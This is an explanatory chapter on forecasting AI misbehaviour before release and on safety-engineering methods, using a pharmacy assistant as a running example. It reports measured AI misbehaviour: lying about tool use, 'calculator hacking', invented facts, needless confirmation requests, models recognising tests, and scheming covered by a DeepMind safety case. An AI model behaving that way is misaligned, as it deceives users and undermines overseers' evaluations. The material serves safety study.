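The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, a collection of prompts hand-picked from real conversations because they had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay would be right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. The three cases still count against the difficult prompts,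 since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change, but the sample is small. Across all 20 categories, the replay predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes correctly.

The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
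| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method is most useful in the first row. The rate of lying about tools was about to triple, and a developer who saw the forecast could have worked on the problem before release. In the last three rows, the rates were forecast to fall but rose.

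OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across all three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any method that accounts for this will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

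The assumption that rates would not change was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the measure the team had registered in advance. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This counts in the method's favour, because large changes matter most to a developer. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't decide beforehand when to trust the replay and when to assume no change.

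The result against the difficult prompts is also less settled than it would appear from a single figure. The forecasts registered before release were closer in 7 of 9 categories, a margin that could easily have been luck, and the improved forecasts were closer in 8. The team then found two mistakes in its figures that had made the replay look more accurate, and correcting them reduced the count to 6. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions and say that the last one shouldn't count as confirmation.

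Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

### The calculator that went missing

The largest error by far was for *calculator hacking*, in which ChatGPT used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

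There are two ways for a replay to go wrong. People may ask the new model for different things, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. A developer can separate them after release by replaying the new model's own conversations. Here is how that would look for the pharmacy, with invented rates of outdated doses per 10,000 replies:

| Comparison | Rates | What explains the gap |
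|---|---|---|
| Replay of old conversations against replay of new ones | 4 and 5 | Customers' requests have changed |
| Replay of new conversations against real use | 5 and 20 | The replay differs from the real system |
| Replay of old conversations against real use | 4 and 20 | Both |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 5. Changes in the requests account for a factor of 1.25, and the replay itself accounts for the remaining factor of 4. The pharmacy should therefore look for a difference between its test setup and the real one. For example, the test copy of the order system might contain no past orders.

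When Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, most of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. This is plausible for a behaviour that involves a browser, since small differences in how a tool responds could change whether a model uses it. They have since fixed the mismatch, but report no later ChatGPT forecast that would show how much the fix helped.

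Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can expose a failure nobody has thought of. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so reading the old records could not have revealed it. When the researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search for new misbehaviour found it. But they ran the search long after the release, when they already knew about calculator hacking, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. They call the result limited evidence from one fairly frequent behaviour. The search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, so researchers could not use that release to test whether a replay would have given a warning.

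### Does the model notice the test?

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour, as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out. A forecast based on such a test could be too optimistic even if the test covered every use.

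Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model could recognise their replays as tests. They had GPT-5.2 answer real users, replayed conversations and a range of ordinary tests, then asked a separate copy to say which transcripts came from tests. It labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of the real conversations, 5.1 per cent of the replayed ones, and 99 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from every ordinary test. The ordinary tests often had simple giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with homework.

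The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness.

| Source of the transcripts | Mentions being in a safety test | Reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% | 76.0% |

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. It is weaker evidence about a new model, because the replayed conversations were GPT-5.2's own. In a real forecast, the new model would read earlier replies written by another model and might notice that the style isn't its own. Searching the model's reasoning would also miss any awareness it never puts into words.

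### When the system acts as well as answers

The pharmacy's assistant writes draft orders, but the pharmacy can't let an untested model write to the live order system during a replay. If the model tends to delete records, the test itself would cause the loss. The pharmacy also can't easily restore every customer's file to its state last March.

OpenAI addresses this by using a second language model to simulate the tools. When the new model runs a command, the second model makes up the response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A single task can involve hundreds of commands. They gave the second model the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

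To test whether the result was realistic, the researchers showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of the extra help, the figure was 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might see differences that GPT-5.4 can't. The researchers also chose only tasks for which they had the complete code, which leaves out some of the cases that are hardest to reconstruct.

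A more practical check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in the replay with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates roughly matched. The researchers then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report whether it did. OpenAI has kept using the method for its staff's coding agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section of forecasts made this way.

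A simulation of the pharmacy's order system would need at least the customer's past orders and examples of the real system's responses, including error messages. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave, so a simulation in which tools never fail would make the new model look better behaved than it is.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders who want to check a developer's forecast don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free use of ChatGPT in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

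Forecasts from conversations two or three years old were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They picked the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This is surprisingly good for such old data, but some forecasts were much further off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a companion analysis with more models, in which the range had to extend by a factor of about 11 in either direction to cover 95 per cent of the forecasts.

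WildChat did worst on misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate how often a model produces hateful text, but would learn much less about an assistant that places orders.

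Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding it probably matters more for some categories than others. In the companion analysis, it made forecasts of how often a model concealed its uncertainty about three times worse.

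A public collection of chats allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misconduct. Of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both rankings, 53 were in the same order. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may instead mostly reflect ordinary failures too, and they don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking when used as the judge.

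### What a replay can't reach

A replay can't test a new feature, such as reading photographed prescriptions, because no old conversations involve it. OpenAI's replays left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. They also left out conversations from business customers and from people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the pharmacy would have to replay its own records.

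Users change as well. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models then. They now think the most recent conversations would have been a better basis than the longer periods they used. Recent data wouldn't help with a sudden change, such as the closing of the pharmacy's phone line.

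Long interactions are harder to judge because the method replays only one reply, and the old model wrote all the assistant's earlier messages. Suppose a customer writes "cancel my repeat", the old assistant asks which of her four medicines she means, and she answers. If the replay starts from her answer, the new model benefits from a question it might not have asked. A random sample will include some replays that start from her first message, which can reveal whether the new model fails to ask, but not what she would do next. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Those trials can't show whether simulation would help with harms that build up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence. Emotional reliance was one of the categories that the forecast for GPT-5.4 greatly underestimated.

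Replay can't reliably find very rare failures because, as explained earlier, the sample is too small. OpenAI reports a limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments, and recommends deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for rarer failures. The failures that would cause the pharmacy's worst losses may well be rarer than that.

A replay also ends before most of the people in a failure scenario act. The pharmacy can learn from it how many drafts will contain an outdated dose, but not how many of those drafts the pharmacist will approve.

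## How do scenarios change design, testing and operation?

Suppose a replay predicts that the pharmacy's new assistant will write 100 drafts a month with an outdated dose. The double-dose scenario suggests at least seven things the pharmacy could do about them, at different points between the customer's email and her broken hip. (All the pharmacy's numbers in this section are invented.)

| Option | What it could mean for the double dose |
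|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The assistant can repeat the last approved dose but can't write a new one |
| Limit permissions | The assistant can write a new dose only for medicines where a double dose does little harm |
| Add an independent check | Staff confirm each new dose with the clinic, because the pharmacy's own record may contain the same mistake |
| Write a test | Testers send in threads with outdated doses while pharmacists work through a normal queue |
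| Set an alarm | The chief pharmacist gets a message when wrong drafts become more common |
| Prepare a response | Staff can quickly list and ring every customer whose dose has changed |
| Decline to release | The old assistant stays in service |

Tests and alarms protect people only if someone acts on the results, so before running the test, the pharmacy should decide which results would lead it to keep using the old assistant.

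### Why a warning comes last

A "dose changed" banner on the approval screen would take less work to add than most of these options. Engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard if they can, block it if they can't, and rely on a warning only for what remains. A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it every time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security problems with AI agents were no more careful about approving the agents' actions.

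The banner would also usually be a false alarm. Suppose the assistant writes 200,000 drafts a month and 8,000 of them change a dose. In 7,900 of those, the doctor did change the dose. Pharmacists would see 79 false alarms for every real error, and would soon learn to click past the banner.

If the assistant can't write a new dose, it doesn't matter how tired she is. But staff would have to enter all 8,000 changes themselves. At three minutes each, that is 400 hours a month, or the work of two or three people. Some customers would wait longer for medicine they need, which the pharmacy also lists as a loss. And an assistant that only repeats the last dose will repeat a wrong one if the patient's record is wrong.

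Limiting the system's permissions to medicines where a double dose does little harm may be a reasonable compromise. If those medicines account for 6,000 of the 8,000 changes, staff would have to enter only the other 2,000, including those for the blood-pressure tablets. This would take them 100 hours.

The pharmacy's order system has to enforce the limit, because it can reject a forbidden draft whatever the model does. Telling the model "never change the dose of a blood-pressure medicine" is much weaker, because the instruction is only more text for the model to take into account. The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* explains this with the example of a charity whose AI agent is told not to disclose donors' details but can still look them up and email them.

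### Tests and alarms

Testers can check a rule like that fairly conclusively by submitting forbidden drafts and seeing whether the order system rejects them. Testing the model itself is less conclusive. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If customers forward 2,000 threads a month, that rate could produce seven wrong drafts a year, even if the test threads closely resemble the real ones.

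An alarm should go off before anyone is hurt, so a customer's complaint about fainting is too late. Counting the drafts that change a dose would not reveal the problem early. With the new limit, the assistant writes about 1,400 of these drafts a week, and perhaps 17 give a wrong dose. Chance alone would often move the weekly total by 35 or more, so nobody would notice if the wrong ones doubled.

The number of doses that pharmacists correct is a better sign. If they normally catch 14 of the 17, a week with 28 corrections would stand out. A week with only 5 is harder to interpret, because either the assistant has improved or the pharmacists have stopped checking. The pharmacy could find out which by planting a few wrong drafts and removing them before anything ships.

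### The scenario register

The people who wrote a scenario will eventually change jobs or forget why they chose a particular safeguard. A *scenario register* is a list that records, for each scenario, what the organisation decided and why. The pharmacy's entry for the double dose might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, who can suspend the assistant without asking anyone |
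| Assumptions | The assistant is the only program that writes drafts; clinics answer questions about doses within one working day |
| Evidence | Seven drafts in the usage records took their dose from an old email |
| Requirement | The order system rejects any new dose from the assistant unless the medicine is on the low-harm list |
| Test | Testers submit new doses for 200 medicines that aren't on the list, and the order system rejects all of them |
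| Review date | 1 June, and every six months after that |
| Events that reopen the entry | A new tool, a new group of users, a near miss, a changed model |

The owner of each entry should be a person with the authority to act. If an entry is assigned to "the AI team", nobody may take responsibility for it when action is needed.

People tend to leave out the assumptions because they seem too obvious to write down. Suppose a year later the pharmacy buys a program that schedules repeat orders and also writes drafts. The rule covers only the assistant, so the new program can change any dose. Every test of the old rule would still pass, but someone who read the entry would see that its first assumption was now false.

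A review date alone would leave the pharmacy exposed for up to six months after a change like that, so the entry also lists events that prompt a review. One might be a new tool that reads photographed prescriptions. Another might be a new group of users, such as care homes, where one member of staff orders for 40 residents and forwards emails about several at once. After a near miss, the owner should check whether the wrong dose arose in the way the entry describes or in a different way, which would need its own entry.

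### From scenarios to a safety case

A regulator or an insurer may want to know whether the assistant is safe enough overall, which a list of separate scenarios doesn't establish. A safety case is meant to answer that question with an argument and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. That paper and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie the argument to a particular context. A hospital would therefore learn very little from a case for the pharmacy's assistant, even if it used the same model.

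The pharmacy might claim that customers who order through the assistant get no more wrong doses than customers who order by phone. To support that claim, it would make a smaller claim for each scenario, such as "an outdated dose in an email can't reach a customer unnoticed". The requirement and test results in the register support the smaller claim. A scenario that nobody has dealt with is a reason to doubt the main claim.

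*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers divide the system into parts, ask how each part could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then ask how the parts could cause one together. The last step matters for the pharmacy because its order system can carry an approval over to a rewritten draft, even though the assistant and the order system would each pass their own tests.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

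A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported what six outside reviewers found.

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then drew its own model of the system, worked out for itself how harm could occur, checked the argument step by step and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim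 at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

Much of the information the reviewers found missing is the kind a scenario register holds. They found no structured record of hazards with their causes, consequences and severity, and no link from each test to a requirement. The case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but didn't specify which changes would invalidate it sooner. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers modeled the system as eleven components, including tools, memory, permissions and human reviewers, but Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

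Some of the missing documents may exist inside Google DeepMind. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release.

The reviewers' own analysis of routes to harm includes several that require no hostile intent from any person or from the model. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to live services. The agent changes some routing or traffic-limit settings, and the automated checks pass. A colleague, in much the same position as the pharmacist, approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic next rises, the failure spreads through Google Cloud and takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. In another, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that mistakenly includes powerful credentials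 and an open internet connection. The reviewers also describe a slower route, in which staff hand over more and more work until nobody understands the systems well enough to step in.

The reviewers rated the routes that start with an employee's mistake as moderately plausible without further safeguards, and concluded that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm. These ratings are the team's judgement after a brainstorm, but the reviewers also give two historical examples of ordinary errors that got past ordinary controls:

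- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, although the estimate they cite was for *up to* £2.3 billion.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

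The reviewers used these examples to challenge a premise of the case, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither incident involved a language model, but a coding agent with the same access could make the same kind of mistake.

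The claim at the top of Google DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A reader who saw only that sentence would reasonably think it covered a bad configuration change. Google DeepMind could reply that its case was about a model with bad goals and that ordinary mistakes were outside its scope, but the claim was broader than that.

The full review took about four person-months, which is a lot for a company about to release a model. But the reviewers had already listed many of the problems after their first reading. The pharmacy could learn a good deal by giving its case to an experienced outsider for a day, especially one who hadn't seen the pharmacy's list of scenarios.

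### Can the method work for very capable AI?

Some critics see a more basic problem than missing documents. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying these engineering methods to very capable AI soon raises unsolved scientific questions. Researchers already study these questions in *agent foundations*, the theory of what goals, agents and reasoning are, according to Long.

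Long, a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, starts with the system boundary and the conditions of use. Designers who draw the boundary too tightly miss risks they are responsible for, while drawing it too widely makes them answer for risks they can't control. The pharmacy can set a workable boundary by limiting its assistant to typed emails about a customer's own medicines. Such a limit seems much harder to set for a system that can take on almost any task and perhaps build its own tools for it.

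Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and claims that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover is criticising a proposal to make a company halt development until it satisfies outside auditors. Without a mature science of risk assessment, Westover expects auditors to make arbitrary decisions and commercial pressure to push them towards approval, so that companies continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Even perfect decisions about releases would not address other dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model.

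The best reply is that writing a safety case shows exactly what is not yet known. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns AI systems trained through debate. It rests on four claims: the system has become good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the system won't become much less honest in use, and some errors are tolerable where it is used. The sketch then lists the research problems to solve before the argument becomes compelling, and researchers can work on each one separately.

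This is a better answer to Long than to Westover. An unfinished argument is useful to a researcher, and to an auditor who can block the model's release. But the list of gaps won't protect anyone if the company can release the model anyway.

### Acting out an incident

In a *tabletop exercise*, staff sit together and act out an incident while an organiser feeds them news of it. The pharmacy's might begin at five o'clock on a Friday, when a clinic rings to report that a patient has received a double dose. Ten minutes later the organiser announces two more cases. Someone proposes suspending the assistant, but the chief pharmacist, the only person who can, is on a plane. Someone else offers to ring every customer whose dose has changed, and learns that the list takes two days to produce.

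A software test would have found neither problem. But people in an exercise only describe what they would do, so a manager who says "we'd have the list in an hour" may be wrong. It's better to ask the manager to produce the list.

Governments have run several exercises about AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in a simulated crisis. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024 but didn't publish what the simulated incident was, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure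 tried out a draft plan for working together on such incidents (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*), which is probably the easiest way to find gaps in a response plan. In April 2026, the US Army held an exercise with more than a dozen companies to get advice on which automated defences to invest in, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

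Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

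OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but said these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's position is reasonable, since a pharmacy could rehearse its response to a double dose without expecting one.

However, the planning that Curi describes is mostly political. It focuses on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow a disaster. That wouldn't prepare a company for the practical work, such as shutting down a system or warning the people it has harmed. The report doesn't reveal whether the companies also rehearse this work, and OpenAI's statement is too general to settle the question.

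## How well do people and language models foresee failures?

A company can prepare only for failures that somebody has thought of. The pharmacy's analysts have a long list of scenarios, but they can't tell from the list how much is missing. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, using cars, trains and chemical plants. Researchers now test language models on similar tasks.

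### Missing branches

In the best-known experiment, first published in 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed 93 people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The tree had six kinds of cause and a branch for "all other problems", as they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. Another 29 people did the same with three branches removed from the tree.

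| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 |
| Starting system | 20 | Not shown |
| Ignition | 14 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the three causes that were removed from the second group's tree. If the second group had allowed for those causes, its figure for "all other problems" would have been about 47. It was 14, because people attributed most of the missing share to the causes they could still see.

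The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics gave "all other problems" a figure of 22, when it should have been 44. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into "other" and the ordinary participants moved about 16 per cent. But the mechanics still missed more than half of it, and there were only 29 of them across both versions of the tree.

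The "correct" figures in this experiment are other people's estimates, not repair records. Some of the shift may also be reasonable, since a person who can't find "ignition" might count an ignition fault under "engine". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: this kind of ambiguity, people's failure to think of the missing causes, and how much they believed the story they were told.

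In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. A pharmacy manager who reads a short list of scenarios could make the same mistake and conclude that the assistant is safe. Asking each new reviewer to write a list before seeing the existing one would help.

The causes that come to mind also depend on what people have heard about. Slovic and colleagues report that diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents did, but two newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People thought the two caused about the same number of deaths. The researchers caution that newspapers may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them. Either way, a pharmacy team that has just read about hackers will probably think of a stolen database before a customer who can't renew her epilepsy tablets.

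Experts can be too sure of their estimates even when they know which failure to consider. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1 in 100.

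Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts overlook routes to disaster, such as forgetting that people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which encourages people to build on flood plains, and the average yearly damage can end up higher than before. The pharmacy could use this example to find a new scenario. If the assistant makes repeat orders easy, customers may wait until they have only a few tablets left before ordering, and a wrongful refusal will then do more harm.

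### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA compared

A systematic method should make it harder to leave out a branch. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, but they developed STPA themselves. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared it with fault trees and FMEA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, a study with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart.

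The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, they had two hours of training and up to two hours for the analysis. At the end, each group combined its members' findings into one list of safety requirements for the software.

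| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Groups using STPA reported the most requirements and took the most time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the other two methods as more efficient, but they measured efficiency only by the time taken. The STPA groups reported about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups and took about 23 per cent longer, so they reported slightly more per minute.

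The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent. They would add up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. So either no two groups working on the same system found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the experiment can't support the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find.

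Its other results need some caution too. It had only three lists for each method. The researchers sorted requirements into types partly with a scheme from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA. They counted the requirements but didn't grade their importance, and nobody knew how many requirements a perfect analysis would contain.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined how much the hazards found by the two methods overlapped. One researcher had already used STPA on a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the results, analysed the same system with FMEA. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 30 different hazards between them.

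The researchers give the number in common as 13, but that is a count of FMEA's hazards. Their table matches those 13 to only 11 of STPA's, because STPA twice described as one hazard what FMEA had listed as two. Counted consistently, the results are:

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Each method missed more than a quarter of the hazards on the combined list. The methods found broadly similar types of hazard, though STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other. In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021), two independent teams analysed a concept for an autonomous ship, each using a different method. The paper also proposes combining the two methods.

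The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both researchers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. FMEA found half of STPA's hazards (11 of 22). If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 19 hazards (counted in the same way as STPA's) imply a total of about 38. The two methods found 30 between them, which leaves about 8 on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is easy to find with one method is usually easy to find with the other.

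Only one analyst used each method, so the differences may have come from the analysts. One had 20 years of experience in industry and the other had five years in research. Neither found any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, but the system depends on a driver, who may ignore its warning or rely on it too much. When Becker and colleagues analysed a similar driving system, they listed 22 triggering events from foreseeable misuse. Finding such hazards probably depends less on the method than on whether the analyst thinks to include the driver.

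### Seven teams and one chemical plant

Several teams must study the same system to separate the effect of the analyst from that of the method. In the European ASSURANCE project, seven teams assessed the risks of one ammonia storage facility. They worked independently, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes the plant as having both refrigerated and pressurised tanks, so ammonia could escape in several quite different ways.

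In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared different teams' risk analyses. The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would occur, and of its consequences, differed greatly. The teams that worked with probabilities still largely agreed on how to rank the accidents, but teams that ranked them without probabilities could reach completely different conclusions about which ones mattered most.

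This is a reason to trust a ranking more than the numbers behind it, at least when the analysts use the same approach. The ranking could still be wrong, because teams with similar training can share a blind spot. Ammonia storage is also a familiar technology with a long accident record. Analysts of a new AI system have much less shared experience, so they may agree less.

### Imagining that the failure has happened

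A *premortem* is an easier way to look for missing scenarios. The organiser tells a team to imagine that its project has already failed, and each person writes down why. At the pharmacy, the instruction might be: "It's next December, and we have withdrawn the assistant because a customer was badly hurt. What happened?" Someone who hesitates to criticise a colleague's launch plan may be more willing to answer that question.

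Supporters of the premortem often say that it makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. The figure became popular through a 2007 Harvard Business Review article by Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the exercise. Klein attributed the figure to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind they were. They didn't test whether the reasons were correct, and couldn't have done so for imaginary events, so their experiment doesn't support that claim. They also found that treating the outcome as certain mattered more than imagining it in the past. The pharmacy might therefore do just as well by saying "the assistant will hurt someone next year; explain how".

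Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another technique, such as listing the plan's weaknesses. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. This is probably useful, since people tend to be overconfident. But the researchers didn't show that the premortem would have prevented any failures, and a technique that made people doubt every plan would get the same result.

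The main reason to run a premortem is that it takes little time, perhaps an hour. It is worthwhile if it yields one plausible scenario that wasn't on the list.

### How AI teams look for hazards

Students in an experiment work in a quiet room with a guide to the method and no product to launch, conditions that practitioners may not have. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked eight people how hazard analysis is done in practice. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught AI software engineering.

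They reported that formal methods are used mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skip the work because it takes time and nobody rewards it. Some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards because knowing about a hazard could make them liable for it. The teams that did look usually tracked hazards in spreadsheets that had to be updated by hand.

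Engineers did most of the work. One participant said that a designer was usually left out of these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". At the pharmacy, choosing people by job title in this way would exclude the pharmacist, who knows about the standing approvals that don't appear in any conversation record.

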